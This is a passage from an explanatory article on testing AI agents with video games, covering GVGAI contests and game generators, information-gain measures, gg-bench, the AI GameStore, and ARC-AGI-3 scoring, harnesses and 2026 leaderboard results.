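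Differences in exploration probably explain only part of the gap between people and the models. While exploring, people triggered 92.5 percent of the rules in the worlds' programs, and the first five models still triggered between 69 and 83 percent. An agent that could run these programs, and so had access to the rules, also scored well below the human baseline. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from using rules badly rather than failing to learn them.

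### What makes a comparison with people fair?

The human baseline of 90.2 percent is based on the 80th percentile of scores from the twenty people who attempted each task, not the average. If five of the twenty solve a pass-or-fail task, the baseline for it is 100 percent. A model that also solved such tasks a quarter of the time would average 25 percent, because each model had only one attempt. Warrier and colleagues chose this baseline because some online participants make little effort. That is a real problem, but the baseline means that a model's typical attempt is compared with a good human one.

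Practice and prior knowledge are hard to equalise between people and machines. Tsividis's team excluded results from people who had already played a game, but no study can exclude what players know from everyday life, such as how to use keys and avoid fire. Showing objects as plain coloured squares removes some of this advantage. Language models have a different advantage, because their training text includes a great deal about games.

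Instructions should give people and machines the same information. Tsividis's team told people which keys they could use and to work out the rest. AutumnBench gave people an interactive tutorial but gave models a written description. When the researchers added examples from the tutorial to the models' instructions on 24 tasks, o3's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.22, but Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 0.26 to 0.14. With so few tasks, neither change is strong evidence that the examples helped or hurt.

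Reaction time matters if the game keeps moving while the player thinks. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 games adapted from popular commercial ones. People played each game for two minutes in real time. For the models, the game paused every second while they chose their actions for the next second. The best model scored 8.5 percent of the human median. The models did about as badly in games that didn't need much quick coordination, so slow reactions were probably not the main cause.

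The 8.5 percent also depends on how the researchers averaged the scores. They used a geometric mean, which gives great weight to very low scores, and counted anything below 1 percent of the human median as 1 percent. A model that scored 30 percent on two thirds of the games and 1 percent on the rest would get 30<sup>2/3</sup> ≈ 9.7 percent, although its ordinary average would be about 20 percent.

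Whether people or machines learn a new game faster can depend on whether speed is measured in actions or minutes. EMPA matched people in the number of actions, but the game paused while it planned, and it could use up to 24 hours of computing time per game. The models in the AI GameStore had the same two minutes of game time as people but took 12 to 18 times as long to play. Dubey's learning agent needed 4 million actions, which would take 22 hours at the pace of the human players, though a fast simulator could run them much sooner. Actions are the better measure when attempts must be kept few, as with a robot that may break when it falls, while minutes matter more when the environment keeps changing as the agent plans, as in driving.

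## How are test games generated, and which ones tell agents apart?

Each GVGAI contest used up ten secret games, and people had to write the replacements. A program that designed good games could supply as many as the organisers wanted, so they also ran contests for such programs. They split the job into two tracks, one for designing levels for a given game and one for writing rules for a given level.

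### Level generators

A level generator received a game's sprites, interaction rules, ending conditions and level mapping. It returned a level as a grid of characters, like the corridor in the key-and-door game. It could also use the forward model to let agents play a draft level.

A *constructive* generator builds a level in one pass, using rules of thumb. The organisers' sample version lays out the walls, puts the avatar in a random empty cell and places anything deadly far from it. It then adds enough goal objects to stop the game from ending immediately. It is quick but never checks that the level is winnable.

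A *search-based* generator makes many levels, has agents play them and keeps modifying the best ones. The organisers' sample generator searches for levels where OLETS does much better than an agent that looks only one move ahead. Amy12, an entry in the 2016 contest, measured suspense by counting how many of the available actions would lead to defeat at each moment. It aimed for levels with three peaks of suspense, where half the actions would lead to defeat.

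In the 2016 contest, visitors to an AI conference played two levels at a time and said which they preferred. They chose levels by the winner, Easablade, 78.4 percent of the time, compared with 40.3 percent for the runner-up. Easablade was the only entry that didn't test its levels by simulation. It generated them with a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell repeatedly changes according to its neighbours.

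Perez-Liebana and colleagues think people liked Easablade's uncluttered, attractive layouts. But most of its levels were easy or impossible to beat, which makes them poor tests of agents. The organisers cancelled the 2017 contest after receiving only one entry, which designed levels from a recording of a player's key presses. The rule generation track, which began the same year, received no entries.

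### Rule generators

*General Video Game Rule Generation* (Khalifa, Green and colleagues, 2019) describes the other track, in which a program receives a list of sprites and one level and has five hours to write the interaction rules and ending conditions. For example, the way an alien moves is fixed, but the program decides what happens when it touches the player.

The constructive sample generator bases its rules on how the sprites behave. If one sprite chases another, the generator makes contact deadly for the one being chased. If a sprite moves at random, the generator chooses, with effectively even odds, whether the sprite kills the avatar or the avatar kills the sprite for a point.

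The search-based generator starts with 50 sets of rules and improves them by evolution. OLETS, plain MCTS and a random agent play each game, and each agent gets a result *O* between 0 and 1, of which 90 percent depends on its win rate and 10 percent on its score. The main part of the game's rating is

(*O*<sub>OLETS</sub> − *O*<sub>MCTS</sub>) × (*O*<sub>MCTS</sub> − *O*<sub>random</sub>)

If OLETS gets 0.8, MCTS 0.5 and the random agent 0.1, the rating is (0.8 − 0.5) × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.12. If all three do equally well, it is zero. The formula as printed has a flaw, because it can also give a good rating to a game in which the stronger agents do worse. If the random agent beats MCTS and MCTS beats OLETS, both differences are negative, so their product is positive.

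Khalifa's team asked people to compare pairs of generated games, and people clearly preferred one game in 102 of 161 comparisons. They preferred the constructive generator's games to the search-based generator's in 32 of 46 comparisons, and to the random generator's in 23 of 26.

In Aliens, the search-based generator lost all 14 of its comparisons with the constructive generator. The researchers had ruled out games in which sprites were off screen more than 30 percent of the time. The search ended up with a rule that froze every sprite until time ran out, which was the easiest way to meet this condition.

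### Do good games separate good players from bad ones?

The idea behind that rating comes from Nielsen, Barros and colleagues' *General video game evaluation using relative algorithm performance profiles* (2015). They argue that understanding a game requires playing it, so a program that judges games must also be able to play them. A *relative algorithm performance profile* is the pattern of results that different agents get in a game. In a good game, strong agents should do much better than weak ones.

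In *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL*, Nielsen, Barros and colleagues used three groups of games to compare DeepSearch, their strongest agent, with an agent that did nothing. They took 13 games designed by people, made ten altered copies of each by randomly changing some of the interaction rules, and generated 400 more games entirely at random. A game got a perfect rating of 1 if the relative difference between the two agents was as large as possible in both score and win rate.

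| Games | Number tested | Perfect ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by people | 13 | 12 | 92% |
| Altered copies | 130 | 23 | 18% |
| Random | 400 | 4 | 1% |

The designed games had an advantage because the researchers had left out those that no agent played well, all of which were puzzles. The rating also shows that playing is better than doing nothing, but not by how much. A relative difference divides the gap by the larger value, so if the idle agent never wins, a game that DeepSearch wins once in ten plays gets the same rating for wins as one it always wins.

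The team then evolved 54 games, penalizing those that an agent could win within 50 ticks or could never lose. Forty-six had nearly perfect ratings, but the researchers considered none of them to be of reasonably high quality. In one version of Boulderdash, gems stay in place when collected, so the player can stand on one gem for about a second and then head for the exit. In another game, the player wins by walking the avatar into a cog that kills it, and loses if a randomly moving bat reaches the cog first.

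In several evolved games, the outcome hardly depended on the player. Nielsen and colleagues blame the small number of plays, since luck can look like skill when each agent plays only six times. More plays would have lengthened the evaluation, which could already take over three hours for one generation of 50 games.

More plays would not help if all the agents had the same weakness. If none of them can solve a clever puzzle, its profile looks like that of a broken game that nobody can win. DigDug was the only designed game without a perfect rating. It got 0.5 because DeepSearch never won it.

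In *Matching Games and Algorithms for General Video Game Playing*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2016) had 23 agents play 49 GVGAI games 25 times each, then grouped the games by which agents won them. Most agents easily beat the games in one group, a particular set of agents beat most of those in another, and MCTS agents did especially well in a third. The remaining 22 games were hard for every agent. No agent won DigDug, RealSokoban, Superman or RealPortals, so a generator guided by these agents would have rejected all four.

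Bontrager's team also grouped the games by 14 features of their VGDL descriptions, such as whether the avatar can die and what share of the sprites are harmful. The two groupings agreed on only 40.8 percent of the games, so these features did not predict well which agents would succeed. This supports the view that judging a game requires playing it.

### How much a result reveals about the agent

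Performance profiles require researchers to decide beforehand which agents are strong. *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems* (Stephenson, Levine and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by measuring how well a game's results identify the agent that played. Suppose someone picks one of several agents and reveals only its average result. The game's *information gain* is how much this result reduces the uncertainty about which agent was picked.

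If agent 1's average result is *μ*<sub>1</sub>, the probability that it came from agent 2 is proportional to

exp(−(*μ*<sub>1</sub> − *μ*<sub>2</sub>)² / 2(*σ*<sub>1</sub> + *σ*<sub>2</sub>)²) / (*σ*<sub>1</sub> + *σ*<sub>2</sub>)

where *μ*<sub>2</sub> is agent 2's average and each *σ* measures how much an agent's results vary. The researcher calculates this for every agent and scales the probabilities to add up to 1. The remaining uncertainty, in bits, is −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*.

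Take three agents that each play two games, with *σ* = 5 in every case:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1: average score | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Probability of each agent, given a score of 10 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Game 2: average score | 48 | 50 | 52 |
| Probability of each agent, given a score of 48 | 34% | 34% | 32% |

Before seeing a score, the uncertainty about which of the three agents played is log<sub>2</sub> 3 = 1.585 bits. In game 1, a score of 10 almost certainly came from agent A. Averaged over the three agents, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.006 bits, so the game provides 1.579 bits of information. In game 2, the agents' average scores differ by much less than each agent's scores normally vary, so the game provides less than 0.001 bits.

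Two games can also provide the same information. If agents A and B both score 10 and agent C scores 90, the game gives 0.92 bits, because it identifies C but doesn't distinguish A from B. A second game that singles out C would add no information, but one that singles out A would allow all three to be identified.

Stephenson's team applied the measure to 27 agents and 108 games, using almost four million plays. The maximum possible was log<sub>2</sub> 27 = 4.75 bits. Freeway was the most informative game, with 1.89 bits from win rates and scores combined. Invest came next with 1.62 bits, all of it from scores, because every agent eventually loses that game.

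The researchers then built a set of ten games, each time adding the one that contributed the most new information. Freeway, Invest, Labyrinth Dual and Tercio together gave 4.23 bits, and all ten gave 4.68. Intersection was the third most informative game by itself but wasn't chosen, probably because it is so similar to Freeway. Invest and the fifth choice, SisterSaviour, are both among the six deceptive games the researchers had added to the collection, so some games designed to expose particular weaknesses were also good at telling agents apart.

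However, a game can identify agents without showing which is better. As with performance profiles, a game in which every agent fails in the same way provides no information until someone builds an agent that can play it. Stephenson and colleagues therefore say there is no "true" set of most informative games. They recommend a small set for early experiments, followed by a larger one.

They also found that they could make nearly any of the agents rank first by choosing the right set of games. Contest organisers can therefore influence who wins through their choice of games, even if they keep the games secret and run every agent fairly.

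### Games written by language models

Language models can write a whole game, including its rules and code. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o1 to create gg-bench, a set of two-player strategy games. For each of 1,000 games, the model wrote a rulebook, a program and an explanation of the possible moves. The researchers removed games that crashed, went on too long or needed too much computation.

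For each remaining game, they trained an agent by having it play against itself for a million steps, and saved four versions along the way. They kept the game only if one version beat another more than 80 percent of the time, and used the losing version as the opponent for language models. This was meant to ensure that a skilled player could win. They ended up with 126 games.

If each pair of versions played six matches, as the description suggests, a game could easily pass this check by luck. In a game of pure chance without draws, one side would win at least five of six matches about 22 percent of the time. With six pairs, at least one would produce such a result about 77 percent of the time.

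Language models received the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves. The three models trained to reason won 31 to 36 percent of their games, while the ordinary models won 7 to 10 percent. Their opponents had the advantage of simulating 100 continuations before each move. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

The AI GameStore, which Ying and colleagues built in 2026, starts from games that people already enjoy. The researchers took 7,500 entries from Apple's charts in 15 countries and 500 independent games from Steam. They kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then selected games that were playable within a few minutes, had a measurable score and didn't require specialist knowledge.

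Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each of the 100 games chosen. A language model also wrote tests and fixed the bugs they revealed. One of the researchers then played each game and described what was wrong, and the model revised the code. Games went through an average of 4.7 rounds of this feedback and revision, and producing a finished game took about half an hour. Three people rated how much each game relied on each of seven abilities, such as memory and planning.

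The collection separated people from the seven models tested much more clearly than it separated the models from each other. All seven scored far below the human median, but the differences between the top six were not statistically significant.

### Hand-made or generated games?

Cost is no longer a good reason to keep reusing old games. The gg-bench collection cost $1,162 to write, or about $9 for each game kept, not counting the cost of training opponents. Testing o1 on it cost more, at $2,547. Even if a person spent half an hour checking each game, a set of ten would take only five hours, so organizers could use a new set for every contest.

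Generated games can still lack variety, partly because automatic checks favour games that are easy to program. Filtering raised the share of number games in gg-bench from 20 to 37 percent and cut the share of combat games from 31 to 9 percent. The AI GameStore's games are more varied in theme, but they demand little memory or learning of hidden rules, averaging 0.2 and 0.5 respectively on a scale from 0 to 5. A designer can instead make a game that requires memory in order to test it.

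People also still have to check that a generated game works as described. Verma and colleagues played ten of their 126 games and found that each matched its rules. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because even if a quarter of the games were faulty, a sample of ten would have about a 6 percent chance of including none of them. In the AI GameStore, someone played every game, and players separately rated the games' mechanics as very similar to the originals' (85.6 out of 100, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games).

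That similarity makes the games more likely to be sensible and enjoyable, but also more familiar to a language model. The researchers keep 90 percent of their games private, which hides the code, but a model may still know the ideas behind it from guides to the original games, some of which are among the most popular in the world.

Games that a model generates can be familiar too. When Verma's team used GPT-4o as the designer, only 10 of its 1,000 games passed the checks, and 8 of those were almost identical variants of tic-tac-toe. The games by o1 were much more diverse, and plagiarism-detection software found only moderate similarity between their programs, but it compared them only with each other and not with existing games. In one of o1's games, Isolation, players claim squares on a line until someone cannot move, and no square can be claimed if it is next to one already claimed. Mathematicians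 know this game as Node Kayles.

Many of GVGAI's hand-made games were versions of arcade classics, so hand-made games are not automatically safer in this respect. It matters more whether someone has deliberately added something unfamiliar, as the ARC Prize Foundation's game studio tried to do for ARC-AGI-3. A cheaper option is to have people alter generated games. Two students proposed new rules for 30 of the AI GameStore's games, and a language model programmed the changes. In one game, a cat that used to stay on its platform can now chase the mouse anywhere but sees only what is in its line of sight, so the player has to work out where to hide. Ying's team has not yet tested any models on these variants.

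## How well do language models play unfamiliar games?

In March 2026, no language model scored above 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of games without instructions. By November, models from several companies had scored above 97 percent. The rise came partly from better models and partly from better software around them. An earlier experiment with GVGAI's games is a useful comparison because the models in it had the rules from the start.

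### GVGAI's rules in plain English

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) connected language models to 118 GVGAI games. Its software turns a game's VGDL description into English sentences and draws the board as a grid of text characters. At every step, the model receives the rules, the board, the meaning of each character, the avatar's position and the available actions, and replies with one action. The model gets no record of earlier boards or moves.

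This lack of memory would do little harm in the key-and-door game, because the avatar becomes a different character once it has the key. It could matter more in other games where, for example, a single board may not show which way a monster is moving.

The translation also has to be correct. For example, the paper translates the rule `avatar key > killSprite` into a sentence in which the key disappears and the avatar obtains it. But VGDL applies this effect to the first sprite named, so the rule as printed would remove the avatar. This is probably a slip in the paper, but if the software made the same mistake, the models would have read that a deadly object was useful.

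Li's team first ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, twice on each of 540 levels. It won 10.27 percent of its plays and never won on 477 of the levels. Its wins, about 111 in total, therefore came from only 63 levels, and it must have won both times on most of them, so luck explains little of which levels it won. About half of its actions left the score and the board unchanged or undid a recent move.

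The team then chose six games of varying difficulty and ran nine models on them, with 25 plays per game. The table gives win rates in percent for the five best models and two of GVGAI's planning agents.

| Agent | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | RealSokoban | Sokoban | Zelda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 100 | 56 | 68 | 0 | 24 | 76 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 68 | 76 | 54 |
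| o3-mini | 80 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 52 | 72 | 41 |
| DeepSeek R3.2 | 28 | 0 | 60 | 24 | 56 | 64 | 39 |
| Plain MCTS | 100 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 24 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 0 | 36 | 4 | 28 | 8 | 15 |
| DeepSeek Chat 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 10 |

The other four models won no more than 12 percent of their plays in any game. Li and colleagues write that the planning agents performed best overall, but Gemini 3 Flash has the same average as OLETS, the 2014 contest winner, and three of the language models beat plain MCTS. The two kinds of agent also faced different tasks, since OLETS had a simulator but no rules, while the language models had the rules but had to work out the consequences themselves.

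None of the nine models won any play of Boulderdash, where the player digs for gems while dodging enemies and falling boulders. The levels are large, the enemies are fast, and digging in the wrong order can trap the player permanently. More surprisingly, DeepSeek R3.2 won 6 of its 25 plays of RealSokoban, which none of the 23 agents that Bontrager's team tested in 2016 could win. The game's levels come from a public collection, so the model's training text may have included some of the solutions.

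All nine models are now old, and their zeros in Boulderdash are not evidence of how well the models of December 2026 would play. The games were not really unfamiliar, since GVGAI's files are public and Sokoban, Zelda and Boulderdash are famous.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation tried to test models on unfamiliar games without giving them the rules. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* describes games shown on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Models learned from the original prompt that they were playing a game and that their goal was to win, but they had to work out for themselves what the keys did and what counted as winning.

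Nothing moves until the player acts, so slow models aren't at a disadvantage. The designers also left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". Players therefore can't use some of the knowledge that helped people in Dubey's experiments, but they can still use basic ideas about objects, shapes, gravity and creatures with goals. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

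There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models over the internet and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The private games are harder, and most of what happens in them doesn't appear in the public games.

This difference is deliberate. The foundation's two earlier tests used static puzzles, and the hidden puzzles resembled the public ones, so a developer could get a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number in the puzzles, although the prompt had not explained the numbering or mentioned the test.

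The designers also checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. For example, two games that each take 100 lines to solve would fail this check if a single 90-line program solved both.

Then they had programs play at random for up to a million steps, to make sure that nobody could solve levels beyond the tutorial by luck. The limit for those levels is one random solution in 10,000 attempts. Tutorials are exempt, and in the game ls20, random play solves the first level once in 355 attempts. GVGAI's learning track had no such check, and its random agent regularly beat most of the entries.

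Finally, ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. Its statement that people can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people finished each game, not that a typical person could finish all of them.

### What a score means

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. If *h* is the human number of actions for a level and *a* is the agent's, the level's score is

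*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

The human number is how many actions the middle-ranked person took, among those who completed the level. If that person took 20 actions, an agent that takes 25 scores (20/25)² = 64 percent, and one that takes 40 scores 25 percent. The foundation stops commercial models once they have used five times the human number of actions, so the lowest score they can get for completing a level is about 4 percent.

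Only actions in the game count. A model can write pages of reasoning or run its own simulations between moves without losing any points.

Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, which add up to 15. An agent that matches people on the first two levels and gets stuck on the third scores (1 + 2)/15 = 20 percent. (The report uses five levels in its formula and examples, although it also states that every game has at least six.)

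The report is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. The text gives it as 115 percent, but the formula squares the ratio after capping it at 1.15, which allows 132 percent. The difference matters when quick levels make up for a slow one. An agent that earns the maximum on the first four levels but needs twice as many actions as people on the fifth would score 96.5 percent for the game under the formula and 85 percent under the text.

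Under either version, a game's total cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completes, so no agent can score above 100 percent. But an agent can reach 100 percent without matching people on every level.

### From 0.5 to 100 percent

A *harness* is the software that gives a language model observations, memory and tools and passes on its actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two. The *standard harness* works the same way for every model and lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. A *provider adapter* uses features of the model provider's own interface. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

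The table shows how scores on the foundation's 55 test games rose during 2026, in percent.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
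| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report on the results the foundation released on December 4. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 97.7 percent for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. It was presumably the adapter, since the standard score is much lower.

Progress was slow at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The July score for Opus 5 may be a little low because, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was time to test the model at only one of its reasoning settings.

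The improvement has not reached every model. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which came out in November, solved 81.7 percent of the harder static puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, but scored 2.55 percent on the games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on the puzzles and 7.8 percent on the games. Working out a rule from prepared examples is evidently not enough for the games, where a player has to decide what to try to get informative examples.

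Matching the human baseline on this scale is also harder than matching the average tester, who scored 48 percent on the public games, according to OpenAI's estimate from the foundation's records of play. Many testers didn't finish, and each unfinished level counts as zero, but the baseline for a level comes only from people who completed it. The private games are harder, so the average tester would probably score lower on them, and GPT-6 Astra was probably ahead of the average person even with the standard harness.

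### How much should a model remember?

In July, OpenAI objected to how the foundation had tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems with the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

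The 175,000-character limit leaves room for at most 42 boards, since each board has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. In one of the public games, people need about 50 actions for the sixth level alone, so by the end of such a level, its first boards would no longer be in the model's input.

OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent. But Opus 5 was scored on the harder private games, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better.

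Memory had made no such difference in GVGAI-LLM. When Li's team gave six of the models a history of earlier boards and moves, their results did not improve significantly. The models were weaker, and the history was limited to 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). There was also less to remember, because every prompt in GVGAI-LLM repeats the rules. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the rules over dozens of moves, and needs some record of what has already happened to do so.

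The foundation kept its harness plain because people who know the games can build their own understanding into the software, and the test then measures their intelligence as well as the model's. In an early trial, researchers designed harnesses around three of the public games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it.

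In his reply to OpenAI, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that are available to every customer. The Decoder quotes him as acknowledging "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, which he considered acceptable as long as they report the settings and the cost clearly.

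When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

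With the standard harness, more reasoning led to much better scores. It also lowered the cost, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning effort set to "none", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

This last result complicates OpenAI's explanation, because there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve at that setting. The adapter must have helped in some other way, perhaps just by giving the model a good record of the game and of its own replies. ARC Prize could test this by turning on the adapter's features one at a time.

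The Next Web also points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although those figures come from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large increase for two months.

The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but loses to it by 2 with the adapters. The adapter scores are more useful to a company that plans to run a model with its normal settings. The standard scores better show how much a model can do with only the notes it writes, although they may underrate a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning.

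### Writing the rules as a program

Some harnesses go further than improving a model's memory. They have the model write the game's rules as a computer program, sometimes called a *code world model*, and plan inside it. After exploring the key-and-door corridor, for example, a model might write this:

```
def step(cell, has_key, move):       # move is -1 (left) or 1 (right)
    new = cell + move
    if new < 1 or (new == 5 and not has_key):
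        return cell, has_key, False  # the avatar stays where it is
    return new, has_key or new == 1, new == 5
```

The function takes the avatar's cell, whether it has the key and the next move. It returns the new cell, whether the avatar now has the key and whether the player has won. The model's first attempt would probably lack the condition about the key, so it would predict that moving right from cell 4 leads to cell 5, but in the real game the avatar would stay in cell 4. The model can use the wrong prediction to find and correct the error, then check the new version against every move so far.

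Once the program is correct, an ordinary search can use it to find the six-move solution. The language model has in effect built the forward model that GVGAI's organisers gave to planning agents. EMPA did something similar, but it could only combine rules from VGDL's vocabulary, whereas a program can express nearly any rule. Planning this way also suits ARC-AGI-3's scoring, because moves inside the program aren't counted.

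Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness of this kind, called Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games with Schema. The same model had scored 13.3 percent on them with the official harness and 38.3 percent with OpenAI's two settings.

Reruns helped Schema's results, however. When Sol scored below 80 on a game, the researchers ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which can make a system look quicker to learn. The games were also public, and the foundation has shown that a public score can mean little by releasing a program that gets 100 percent on them by replaying human moves.

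Hidden games provide better evidence for the approach. The foundation's competition runs entries on private games without internet access, so entrants have to use models they can download. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, running on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent tests its ideas about a game with a few moves at a time. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, which it can consult when the earlier conversation is no longer available. Its best score was 75.56 percent on the leaderboard that entrants could see during the contest.

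Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent. An earlier entry by the team, a small open model that played by writing and running code, had won the foundation's mid-year prize. Faisal adds that in the contest's best paper, a model could use code to search the complete history of its play.

Astra did part of this without a special harness. ARC Prize found that it described unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan moves. In one game, its notes recorded the level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of several moving parts. Such notes serve much the same purpose as a program, though they can't be run.

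### Learning or preparation?

The models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while they play, so anything they learn about a game is in their notes and the conversation. The learning agents in earlier sections instead adjusted their networks over millions of steps. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of ARC-AGI-3's levels, so people no longer need fewer actions than the best machines to learn these games.

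Part of a model's score may still come from preparation. In March, ARC-AGI-3 was a new kind of game for every model tested. By the summer, developers had seen 25 examples and could have trained their models on thousands of imitations. The hidden games were still new, but their format was known. The March and November scores therefore measure somewhat different things, even where the games and the harness stayed the same.

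The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two other leading models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

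Ning thinks this pattern fits a model trained on similar games. Greg Kamradt, one of the people behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result may be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Both agree that Opus 5 improved on Witness as a whole. The evidence so far suggests that the gain outside the benchmark is real but smaller, at least for that model. Opus 5 came out before the scores reached 99 percent, so its results can't show whether the same is true of Astra or Fable 5.2.

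The test games may also have leaked. The foundation has sent the same 55 games through the companies' systems since March, and it acknowledges a small risk of a leak. The competition uses the other 55 games and runs offline. Entries built on open models scored above 70 percent there, so it is unlikely that high scores depend on having seen the games. But people designed those entries specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so they are weaker evidence that a general-purpose model could do the same without preparation.

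Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI systems need explicit models of the world, was impressed by Astra's notes. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects Astra to have more trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC-AGI-3 can't test that expectation because its games show the player the whole board, wait for each move and signal when a level is complete.

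## What do competitions with new games each year gain, and what do they miss?

Two years before Tom Schaul published the first VGDL software, he, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) proposed an ideal test of general intelligence in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*. An agent would play games drawn at random from all those that some language can express, and its average result would measure its general intelligence. A contest like GVGAI approximates this test, but ten new games a year are a small sample and far from a random one.

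### The ideal test and the yearly sample

The proposal starts from a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub>(*π*)

Here *π* is the agent, *V*<sub>*μ*</sub>(*π*) is the total reward it can expect in environment *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of that environment in bits. The sum covers every environment that a computer could run. Legg and Hutter measure complexity as the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, which no general method can compute. Schaul and colleagues restrict the sum to games in a description language and define *K* as the length of the game's description plus the logarithm of its running time.

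Infinitely many games cannot all have the same weight and still add up to a finite total, so some games must count more than others. This weighting favours simple games. A game whose description is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 as much weight, but there can be up to 1,024 times as many descriptions of that length, so complex games still matter as a group.

Since nobody can run every game, Schaul and colleagues propose drawing games with probability proportional to 2<sup>−*K*</sup> and averaging the agent's results. The average needs no further weights because simple games are already drawn more often, and it becomes more accurate as more games are added.

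GVGAI's organisers instead wrote their games by hand, balanced each set and gave every game equal weight. An agent's average therefore estimates how well it plays the sort of game that GVGAI's designers write. The organisers had good reason not to draw games at random, because most random games are trivial or impossible. Schaul and colleagues reply that such games don't affect the ranking, because all agents win them or all agents lose them. But they still take up places in the sample. In the experiment with 400 random VGDL games, only four got a perfect rating for separating a strong agent from an idle one. At that rate, a set of ten random games would have a 90 percent chance of containing none with a perfect rating.

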